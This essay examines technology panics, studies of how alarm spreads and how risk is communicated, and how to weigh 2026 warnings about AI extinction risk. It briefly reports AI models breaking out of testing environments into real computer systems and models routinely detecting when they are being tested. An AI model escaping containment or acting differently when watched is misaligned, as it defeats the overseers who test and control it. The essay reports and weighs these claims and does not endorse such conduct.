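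Hardly anyone now worries about what radio does to children, but the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that the same cycle of panic repeats with each new medium. The first of its four stages is panic creation, when people treat a technology as an outside force that society can do little to steer and blame it for something that already worries them, such as violent teenagers. The second is political outsourcing, when politicians look good by defending children against an industry but leave scientists to find a solution. In the third stage, the scientists start again from nothing because they have no general theory of how media affect children. They first ask whether the new medium is harmful as a whole, and only later which children and which programmes matter. Finally, before they have an answer, a newer technology becomes popular and attention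 moves to it.

Television is a better example of political outsourcing than radio, because most of the argument about radio took place outside science, as Orben acknowledges. An American task force named television violence as a major contributor to violence in the country, although a large British study had found that television did not make children more aggressive. Orben gives Estes Kefauver as an example of an ambitious politician who investigated comic books in 1954, made a name for himself and "ultimately" ran for president, but Kefauver had already run in 1952, after televised hearings on organised crime made him famous.

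If Orben is right, people stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, and nobody had to show that radio was harmless. People who list foolish past fears usually treat abandoned fears as if researchers had refuted them. Orben also drew her examples from technologies that caused a panic, so we can't learn from her account how many new technologies caused none.

Orben was writing about children's leisure, and only part of the cycle, including the incentives for researchers, applies to forecasts of mass death. An alarming topic brings psychologists funding, prestige and attention, and she cites the argument that a science that exists to solve a crisis must keep up an aura of crisis. People who study extinction for a living face the same incentives.

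Other parts of the cycle fit catastrophic forecasts badly. In a media panic, adults worry about other people, usually children, and seldom about themselves, whereas people who forecast extinction expect to die too. Some of the people most afraid of AI build it, unlike the parents who feared radio. Fear of nuclear weapons also persisted after many newer technologies arrived.

More recently, Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University proposed ways to get evidence faster, according to a University of Cambridge summary. The public would report harms to a registry, as people already do with polluted waterways. Governments would begin testing remedies once researchers had "minimum viable evidence", without waiting for proof of what caused the harm. Citizen panels or "science courts", in which experts reach a quick judgement, would set the threshold for evidence and lower it for any company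 that obstructed outside research.

Registries work best for harms that happen often and to one person at a time. They can't collect reports of an extinction, but they could collect reports of smaller failures that bear on the risk. For example, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in summer 2026 that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. A lower threshold for evidence would also let through more false alarms. The chromosome study at Love Canal, which was wrong, might well have passed as minimum viable evidence. But testing a remedy, which officials can stop, does less damage than relocating 700 families.

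### Negative words and clicks

News publishers gain from alarm if frightening headlines attract more readers. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) tested the closely related idea that negative headlines attract more readers. They used past experiments from Upworthy, an American website known in the 2010s for headlines designed to attract clicks. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and compared the results. The researchers started with 22,743 experiments and kept 12,448 after applying rules they had fixed in advance, which left 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They counted the positive and negative words in each headline using a standard list of such words.

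In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%, in relative terms. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would add about three clicks to the average of 139 per 10,000 views.

Each experiment compared headlines for the same story, so better stories can't explain why the negative headlines got more clicks. But the headlines may have differed in other ways, and the dictionary used to identify negative words is crude. Its negative words include "missing" and a swear word that one Upworthy headline used approvingly.

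The study is weaker evidence about alarm than about negativity. When Robertson and colleagues sorted words by emotion, sad words raised the click rate, but words expressing fear slightly lowered it. The experiments also can't show whether readers prefer stories about disaster to stories about other subjects, and choosing which story to run is an editor's bigger decision. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) extends the pattern from clicking to sharing. Publishers therefore probably gain something from negativity, but a difference of three clicks in 10,000 can't explain why one forecast of extinction reaches a hundred million people while others go unnoticed.

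### Jacob Coxon on television

Coxon's forecast was one that did. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Fortune* reported that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports 115 million views, which can include several by the same person.

The claim changed as it spread. The headline of Durante (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Burns It All Down as He Quits*, changed Coxon's "could kill us all" to "will" and his "by the end of the decade" to "within a decade", which adds about six years. Fortune's headline referred to what Coxon had seen in three years "at the lab", but he had spent four months at Anthropic and most of the three years at OpenAI.

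On 9 September Anderson Cooper interviewed Jacob Coxon on CNN. According to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), Coxon said that AI was not yet a threat to civilisation but that he was frightened by how fast it was improving. Cooper asked whether the companies' calls for regulation were lip service, and Coxon replied that they were "begging to be regulated".

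The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded the next day in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defended Coxon against false stories about his career and accepted his account of what people at the two companies believed, because Coxon had worked at both and Hubinger had backed him up. But Marcus saw less reason to think that such people understand how the world works outside their technical field, and he complained that journalists seldom separate the two kinds of claim. He also said he had never seen anyone who fears extinction explain convincingly how a superintelligent AI with a motive to kill everyone would do it.

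Marcus is right to separate the claims. Coxon's posts are good evidence that some people inside the companies are afraid, but they add little to what outsiders know about the danger. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and was worried about what competition might lead it to do later. His most concrete observation was that AI models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. Marcus's complaint about the missing explanation is a fair reason to lower an estimate of the probability of extinction, but it doesn't show by how much. In his headline, Marcus also rejects the claim that AI will kill all humans by 2030, which is stronger than the claim Coxon made.

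### What AI companies might gain

Marcus also argues that a decade of talk about doom has made AI companies richer and more powerful. He writes that each time somebody warns that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". Investors might well reason that a technology powerful enough to end the world is worth owning, but they would probably have invested in one improving this quickly anyway. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction increases investment.

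Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate their fear rather than exaggerate it for publicity. This is only one man's account of private conversations, but anonymous surveys of the companies' staff could test it.

A second accusation concerns regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Donald Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he was responding to a plan from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block the training or release of a model. He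 also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

Rules like these can protect large companies from small ones, which have less money to spend on audits. In September, when Amodei published an earlier set of proposals, Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already carries out. The compulsory wait is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would most hurt whichever company had the best model, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race.

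Karpf and Sacks both suspect that the proposals serve Anthropic, but they draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Karpf, who thinks Amodei is sincere, wants tougher rules. He predicts that outside evaluators who worked in Anthropic's offices without legal powers, for a fraction of its engineers' pay, would end up applying for jobs there. Sacks wants less regulation. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rely on product liability, which lets people sue after harm happens, rather than a system of official approval. Since both men suspect Anthropic's motives, that suspicion is no reason to prefer one position over the other. Product liability, however, would be no use after human extinction.

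In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which he regards as descendants of *The Limits to Growth*, are "design documents, not forecasts". He says their writers extract them from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors, so the predictions are targets that AI companies have already set and have trillions of dollars to meet. In his view, if AI then improves on schedule, that shows only that the companies carried out their plans.

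This is a plausible account of why a capability forecast might come true. Chipmakers did something similar with Moore's law. From the 1990s they wrote it into shared industry roadmaps, then invested to keep up with it. A forecast based on what powerful people intend to do still counts as a forecast, and is often a good one. But investment doesn't guarantee the result. Carmakers and technology companies missed many of their own dates for self-driving cars, and AI progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted.

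Recht's argument applies much less to harm, because no company has extinction as a target. He does claim that technologists want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets", but Hubinger and Coxon say they fear that outcome. The argument is most useful on timing, because if the pace of AI depends on how much money people decide to spend, they could choose to slow it by spending less. But in a survey that Orben cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped.

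### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker loses something by giving it. Coxon resigned two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he may profit from talk of doom if Marcus is right that it enriches AI companies. Mills notes that researchers who left other companies over safety had presumably received their shares first. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports Sacks's suggestion that the resignation was "orchestrated", but that does not fit easily with Coxon giving up his Anthropic shares.

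Sincere resignations are still weak evidence of danger, because journalists report the people who leave and not those who stay. If one employee in a thousand resigned publicly out of fear each year, without having seen anything that outsiders hadn't, a company with 4,000 employees would have about four such resignations a year, however safe its products were.

Companies sometimes make sacrifices too. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. A company that wanted only to advertise its power would have had little reason to do this. But the sacrifice was small, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and the delay supports its reputation for caution, which sets it apart from competitors. The AI Futures Project, the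 group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Karpf had already observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

Warnings may also lose the companies political support. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that politicians were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a liability. If so, a chief executive who wanted good relations with politicians would say less about extinction.

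### Reasons to reassure

In the best-documented cases of companies misleading people about danger, the companies played the danger down. In January 1954 American cigarette makers announced in more than 400 newspapers that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". Fifteen years later an executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". Oil companies also had a motive to reassure the public. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared later temperatures with projections that Exxon's own scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Most of the projections were accurate, and on average they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, yet the company publicly stressed how uncertain climate models were.

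Orben and Matias think that technology executives now exploit slow science in the same way. Some have allegedly refused to spend substantial money on safety research without causal evidence of harm, and they also decline to fund gathering that evidence.

AI companies have commercial reasons to sound calm. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and investors don't want to hear that a product may bring lawsuits, bans or worse. Businesses that sell AI tools to hospitals and banks need their customers to trust them. Politicians can gain from reassurance too, as the Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. Sacks, a technology investor, told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". People who discount Amodei's warnings because he has something to sell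 have a similar reason to discount Sacks's claim.

### What a motive can change

People's motives don't show whether their forecasts are true. In 1977, makers of saccharin and diet drinks campaigned against a proposed American ban, arguing that cancer in rats was weak evidence of a risk to people. They had the same kind of financial motive as the cigarette makers, but later research supported them. Scientists found out which industry was right by studying rats and smokers.

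Motives matter more when a speaker offers nothing else to check. Anyone can check Exxon's projections against the temperature record, but no such record exists for Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Readers have to decide how far to trust him, so it matters that he works for a company that might profit or suffer from his warning. The more likely he would have been to give that figure without seeing any sign of danger, the less weight it deserves. Likewise, Sacks's remark about panic is a reason to worry less only if he would have said something different had the danger been real.

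## Controlled experiments on how alarm spreads and whether communication corrects it

Nobody can observe how worried the public would have been in September 2026 if Coxon hadn't resigned, but experimenters can make a similar comparison on a small scale. They randomly give some people an alarming message and others a calmer one, so any later difference between the groups must come from the message or from chance. Most participants were students or online volunteers judging fairly ordinary hazards, such as chemicals in food or soap, so applying the results to forecasts of human extinction takes some guesswork.

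### Paying to remove a risk

Removing a risk should be worth about ten times as much when the risk is ten times as large, at least while the sums are small. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, tested whether people behave this way by asking 83 law students at the University of Chicago the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was one in a million for some students and one in 100,000 for others, and some also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, put the same questions to 67 students at Harvard. The table gives the average answers.

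| | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain description | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago, vivid description | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain description | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard, vivid description | $212 | $250 | 1.2 |

When the risk was ten times larger, the amounts people would pay to remove it never came close to ten times as much, and the Harvard students who read the vivid description would pay hardly any more. Their answers work out to $212 million for each case of cancer prevented when the risk was one in a million, and $25 million when it was one in 100,000. Sunstein calls this probability neglect. He argues that people feeling a strong emotion think about how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is.

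The evidence that emotion makes the difference is weak. The two Harvard groups that read the vivid description had only 15 and 13 members, and at Chicago the effect of the vivid wording was small enough to be chance. The highest of the form's seven possible answers was "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not offer $1,000 to remove the larger one. Each student also saw only one of the two risks, and few people know offhand whether one in 100,000 is a high risk.

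People respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, even when the same people judge both risks and nobody has tried to frighten them. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut should be worth three times as much. The claim that people neglect small probabilities is therefore well supported, but there is less support for the claim that fear increases this neglect.

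The best evidence about fear comes from experiments involving electric shocks. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment that might cost them $20. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the loss and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the experiment threatened a short, painful shock instead, the figures were $7 and $10. Zeckhauser and Sunstein then asked 70 Harvard students how much they would want to be paid to accept a shock. For a shock straight after class, the median answer was $50 whether the shock was certain or had only a 1% chance of happening. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because anyone who asked for less than the experimenters were willing to pay would get the experimenters' price and face the shock.

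If readers of AI forecasts think like these students, Hubinger's "more than 10%" frightens them about as much as 1% would. A forecaster who wanted to alarm them would then achieve little by inflating the probability and more by describing the deaths in detail, as scenario writers do.

Neglect of probability can also make people complacent. Sunstein describes a study that put the chance of dying in a car accident at 0.00000025 per trip. Ninety percent of participants said that at those odds they would not wear a seat belt, although the chance adds up to about 1% over 40,000 trips. People seem to sort risks into safe and unsafe, and a small change in how they think about a danger can move it from one group to the other.

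### Sounding competent

Raising an alarm can also improve the speaker's reputation. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Boyer and Parren (2015) showed American online volunteers two descriptions of the same product and asked which author seemed more competent. The descriptions differed in one important sentence. For a guided trek in the Amazon, one author warned of leeches that could cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds.

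Of the 111 people who spent long enough on the task to have read everything, 73% chose the author who mentioned the leeches and 22% chose the other. When the product was a computer program, 69% chose the author who warned that it might damage the hard disk. The effect was weakest for a recipe, where the only danger was that the meat might turn bitter. In that case, 56% chose the author who gave the warning and 41% chose the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

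Boyer and Parren then replaced the neutral sentences with gloomy ones that mentioned no danger, such as a remark about poverty in the Amazon region. About 71% of participants still preferred the author who mentioned the leeches, so a negative tone alone doesn't explain the result. In another experiment, participants also rated authors who gave warnings as less pleasant, which suggests that warning people makes a speaker seem competent but not more likeable.

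The warning's advantage depended on comparison. When people read one description at a time, those who read the warning first rated its usefulness at 5.4 out of 7, and those who read the neutral text first rated its usefulness at 5.5. The warning scored higher only among people who had already read a description without one. A television debate between an alarmed guest and a calm one resembles the side-by-side test, but someone who sees a single alarming post usually has nothing to compare it with.

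The participants may have been right, because a guide who knows about the leeches probably knows the Amazon better than one who talks about birds. But they had no way to check whether the leeches existed, and an invented danger would have earned its author the same credit. A tourist on the trek will eventually find out, but the audience for a forecast about 2036 has to wait until then.

### Messages passed from person to person

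Most people hear about a danger second-hand. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how the message changes as it passes from person to person. They set up 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six press articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety scientists dispute, and then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second then talked to the third, and so on.

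Much of the content soon disappeared. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, but only three reached the end, all distorted. The chains also ended up on different subjects, one on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. In the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, the tenth person made 24% as many alarming statements as the first, but only 11% as many reassuring ones. At those rates, a message that began half alarming and half reassuring would be 69% alarming by the tenth person.

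They also measured how far a message changed the listener's mind. In their model, people move about 45% of the way from their old opinion towards the message:

new concern = old concern + 0.45 × (alarming share of message − old concern)

Both concern and the alarming share run from 0 to 1, and the alarming share leaves out neutral statements. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% alarming should end at 0.58. But the line that best fitted the data had an extra term of −0.14, which would leave this person at 0.44, hardly more worried than before. This may be because almost nobody had heard of triclosan, so the question about prior concern asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally. The experiment shows clearly that people's talk became more alarming, but less clearly how much more worried they became.

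Whether a message becomes more alarming as people pass it on can depend on their existing views. When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated longer chains on a computer, messages usually became extreme in whichever direction the group already leaned, so a group of optimists would turn a balanced message into a reassuring one. Their real participants were fairly worried about chemicals from the start, and the press coverage also leaned negative. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) classified 36% of the statements in a similar set of triclosan articles as negative and only 9% as positive.

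Stress doesn't necessarily make people spread more alarm. Popovic and colleagues made half of their 141 participants speak in public and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience before reading articles about triclosan. The articles raised concern by 11 points out of 100 among those who had performed these tasks and by 23 points among the others, and those who had performed them also wrote less negative messages. However, participants who said they felt more stressed wrote more alarming messages, so the body's stress response and the feeling of stress may have opposite effects.

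### Putting the balance back

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether showing people the original information corrects a message that has become lopsided through retelling. They arranged 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, in 14 chains. Half of the chains discussed nuclear energy and the other half food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. Each chain split in two at the sixth position, where one person saw only the previous message and the other also read the original articles.

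Messages became more negative along the chains. Across all positions, about 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity grows faster for dreaded hazards. They found a significant rise only along the nuclear chains, but the difference between the two topics' rises was well within chance. Readers' concern also rose by about the same amount for both topics, an average of 13 points out of 100.

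Rereading the articles made people more accurate. They distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% on the branch without the articles, and they added more new information. But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still more negative than the first readers' and not reliably less negative than those on the other branch. With only seven nuclear chains, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

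Jagiello and Hills suggest that the previous person's message led readers to look for facts that confirmed it. People may also give more weight to alarming information, whatever its source. Sunstein describes an experiment in which the economist Kip Viscusi gave people a high and a low estimate of a risk, one from government and the other from industry. Participants treated the high estimate as more informative, whichever side supplied it. If people generally weigh information this way, the negative statements in an article with equal numbers of positive and negative ones will influence readers more.

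It isn't obvious that they should end up there. The experimenters chose the even split, and no scientific finding shows that the good and bad points of nuclear energy deserve equal space. Someone with room for a few sentences might sensibly mention the dangers first, because a friend usually loses more by missing a warning than by missing a reassurance.

People who said they knew more about the topic became less worried after an alarming message. Their own messages about food additives were also less negative, but the effect for nuclear energy was too weak to be sure of. Few people have this kind of knowledge when a technology is new.

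### When alarm loses its advantage

*From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) compared retelling a story with sharing it online, which requires no memory. In the first experiment, 1,080 British volunteers rewrote short stories in chains of three, and more of a story survived when it contained a threat. In the second, 1,200 others said whether they would share the same stories on social media. The threat made no clear difference, although people were more willing to share negative stories. This fits the Upworthy headline experiments, in which negative words attracted clicks but words expressing fear did not.

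In one experiment, reassurance spread better than alarm. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* (Shirado, Crawford and Christakis, 2020) describes an online game played by 2,480 people in 108 groups of 10 to 60. Each player started with $2. A disaster might strike at any moment and take all of it, but a player could pay $1 to escape. Players who avoided the disaster also earned 10 cents for every other person who made the right choice. One member of each group knew whether the disaster was coming. Players could press a "Safe" or "Danger" button, which changed the colour their four neighbours saw.

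Another 168 people played alone, and 43% of the uninformed players among them paid to escape. People in groups escaped less often, which saved them money when there was no disaster and lost them money when there was. "Safe" signals outnumbered "Danger" signals and spread faster, whether or not they were true. The players closest to the informed person did better, but the warning seldom spread much further. In groups of 20, communication raised the share of correct decisions from 52% among isolated players to between 55% and 63%, depending on how the network was arranged, even though it made people less likely to escape real disasters.

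This result may differ from that of the triclosan chains because a player who believed a warning had to give up half of the starting money, whereas worrying about triclosan cost participants nothing. This is only a guess, since the two experiments differ in many other ways. If it is right, people will readily repeat a forecast of AI catastrophe while it is just a topic of conversation, but start reassuring each other once somebody proposes an expensive halt.

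Experience changed the players' behaviour. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, a related experiment with several rounds, false "Safe" signals spread further than true warnings in the first round that ended in disaster, but in later rounds the warnings spread further. People can learn from experience about floods or financial crashes, but not about a catastrophe that kills everyone.

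### Numbers beside words

When Christiano called the risk of an AI takeover "high", his listeners had to guess what he meant. The UN climate panel tries to avoid this problem by giving its terms fixed meanings. "Very unlikely" means a chance below 10%, "unlikely" below 33%, "likely" above 66% and "very likely" above 90%.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand these terms. They showed sentences from the panel's reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Some participants could consult the panel's table of definitions, while others saw the numbers next to the words in each sentence.

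People with only the table tended to read every term as closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very unlikely" as more probable and "very likely" as less probable. Careless answers would produce some of this pattern, since a random error about a chance near zero will usually be too high. But putting numbers inside the sentence brought answers closer to the intended meaning, though many people still missed it. In an earlier study of Americans, Budescu, Han-Hui Por and Stephen Broomell (2012) found that people's opinions about climate change affected how they read the words, and that adding numbers helped whatever those opinions were.

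This improvement takes little effort, and it matters most for rare disasters, because a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25% greatly exaggerates the danger. However, Budescu and colleagues measured what people thought the authors meant. The Harvard students knew the exact probability of a shock, but it made little difference to their answers, so people can understand a number and still not use it.

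Comparisons with familiar risks may help more than a number alone. Sunstein describes experiments in which Peter Sandman and colleagues gave people information about radiation from either nuclear waste, which tends to provoke outrage, or radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. At the same level of risk, people felt much more threatened by the waste. The outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Explaining how the risk compared with normal levels reduced the effect to that of about a 2,000-fold difference.

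Reassurance can even increase alarm. Sunstein cites research in which discussing a tiny risk made people more concerned about it, even when most of the discussion was credible assurance that the risk was tiny. He thinks this happens because talking about a danger makes it easier to picture. This is a problem for the public website he had earlier proposed with Kuran, which would list the probability of each risk, because some visitors might leave more frightened than they arrived.

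### Admitting uncertainty

Experts sometimes hide their uncertainty because they fear that the public will stop trusting them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this fear is justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw a single figure, some a figure with a numerical range, and others a sentence saying that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment ran on the BBC News website, with its readers as participants.

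People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range reduced trust little, if at all. An expert can therefore give a range without losing much trust, but may lose a little more by saying vaguely that nobody can be sure.

These ranges were narrow, though, and they described things that statisticians can measure. A national statistics office might say that unemployment is 4.1%, give or take a few tenths of a point. Published estimates of the probability of extinction by AI run from well under 1% to 50% or more. Readers may not react to such a wide range as calmly as they did to the unemployment figures. Some might reasonably conclude that the experts don't know, and trust them less.

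### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the argument that AI alarm distracts people from present harms. In three experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

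Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Regardless of what they had read, participants were much more concerned about these present harms than about extinction. People therefore don't seem to worry less about one AI danger when they worry more about another.

The experiments didn't test a stronger version of the distraction argument. A person can worry about two problems at once, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper a limited number of reporters. If talk of extinction takes up their time, present harms could get less attention from them even if the public cares about those harms as much as before. To test this, researchers would have to follow budgets and legislation over several years.

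Hoes and Gilardi also found that a few headlines raised concern about extinction, although the headlines gave readers hardly any evidence they could check. The researchers measured this concern immediately afterwards, so the effect may have faded by the next day. Someone who encounters such headlines every week sees many more than the participants did, and could become steadily more worried or get used to them.

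### Crying wolf

Failed forecasts about technology may endanger everyone by leading people to ignore later, accurate ones, as the villagers did in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Tornado warnings offer a good test of this outside the laboratory, because American forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found evidence that false alarms make people take later warnings less seriously. They compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in places with different records of false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more, after allowing for other differences they could measure. They concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives just by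 warning more often, because the extra false alarms would lead to about as many deaths as the extra warnings prevented.

Studies of individual people have more confusing results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But residents' beliefs about the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the true rate and didn't predict whether they protected themselves. It is hard to see how false alarms could have made people complacent if they didn't know their county had many, so some other difference between counties may be responsible.

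JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, and a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents said they took shelter. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act on a warning. The survey relied on what people said they do, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Together the studies suggest that false alarms do some damage, but much less than the fable implies.

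Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect decisions in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Their participants decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads, with a large penalty if they did nothing and the roads froze. A computer program advised them, and it gave some groups more false alarms than others. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were either very common or very rare. Slightly reducing the false alarm rate made no real difference, but participants who were told the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

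This is the strongest evidence here that stating probabilities can help people act sensibly. It seems to contradict the studies of probability neglect, but icy roads in an imaginary town are not very frightening. Participants also found out after every decision whether the temperature had dropped below freezing, so they could learn how much weight to give a 30% chance, whereas people get no such practice with forecasts of extinction.

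False alarms also differ in how much people lose by responding to them. A family that shelters from a tornado that never comes loses part of an evening and will probably shelter again next time. A government that halted AI development for a year over a false alarm would lose far more, and its voters might be less forgiving. If the public does forgive most false alarms, it will still listen when a warning is correct, but forecasters will have less reason to avoid mistakes.

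### What clearer wording cannot supply

If Christiano had given a number with a range, his audience would have known what he believed, but not whether he had good grounds for it. Hubinger stated his figure plainly enough, but no base rate supports it, and better wording can't provide one.

Clear definitions can remove disagreements that come only from wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by AI language models and checked by researchers, cites a survey that asked AI experts about two similar-sounding events. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two people who quoted these dates without the definitions would seem to disagree by 69 years.

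But Sarma and colleagues also report that experts often reach very different conclusions about risk even when they have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data. A writer can describe such a disagreement accurately, for example by printing both estimates and the reasons for each, but readers still have to decide whom to believe.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that a 20% chance of some event "tells a decisionmaker little" about whether a particular action would change that chance. For example, a six-month halt to AI training could lower Shlegeris's 20% to 19% or to 5%. The original forecast is the same in both cases, but a government needs to know how much the halt would reduce the risk before it can judge whether the halt is worthwhile.

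Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the risk would change under different policies. For example, forecasters could give one probability of catastrophe if companies adopt the 60-to-90-day wait between models that Amodei has proposed, and another if they don't. Two such forecasts would be much more useful than a single figure, but harder to check. Companies will either adopt the wait or not, so at most one of the forecasts can be compared with what happens.

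## Bets, archives and institutions that audit themselves

Forecasters rarely face consequences for their mistakes, and a bet is a simple way to change that. The economist Robin Hanson (1995) proposed in *Could Gambling Save Science?* that scientists should stake their reputations this way, because academic institutions tend to reward being popular rather than being right. Two opponents must also agree on how the bet will be resolved before they know the answer.

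### Five metals

Paul Ehrlich once wrote that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in the year 2000. The economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome any shortage, answered by offering to bet $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any end date more than a year away.

Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On 29 September 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper. Ten years later, Simon would pay them the difference if the basket was worth more than $1,000 after adjusting for inflation, and they would pay him if it was worth less.

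All five metals became cheaper in real terms, although the world's population grew by more than 800 million. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07 from Ehrlich by post. Kestenbaum (2014) reports that it came without a note.

Accounts of the bet differ on the money. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a tribute by a friend of Ehrlich's, calls it a bet of $1,000, but that was the value of the basket, and Ehrlich paid $576. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) treats the $576 as the amount by which the $1,000 basket fell. This is inconsistent with its own price figures, which show copper about 20% cheaper and nickel and chromium only slightly cheaper. The basket would have lost less than $576 even if tin and tungsten had become worthless. Ehrlich probably paid in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by 58%,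 so $1,000 in 1980 was equivalent to $1,580, and $576 is 36% of that. The metals had therefore probably lost about a third of their value, not more than half.

### Was Simon lucky?

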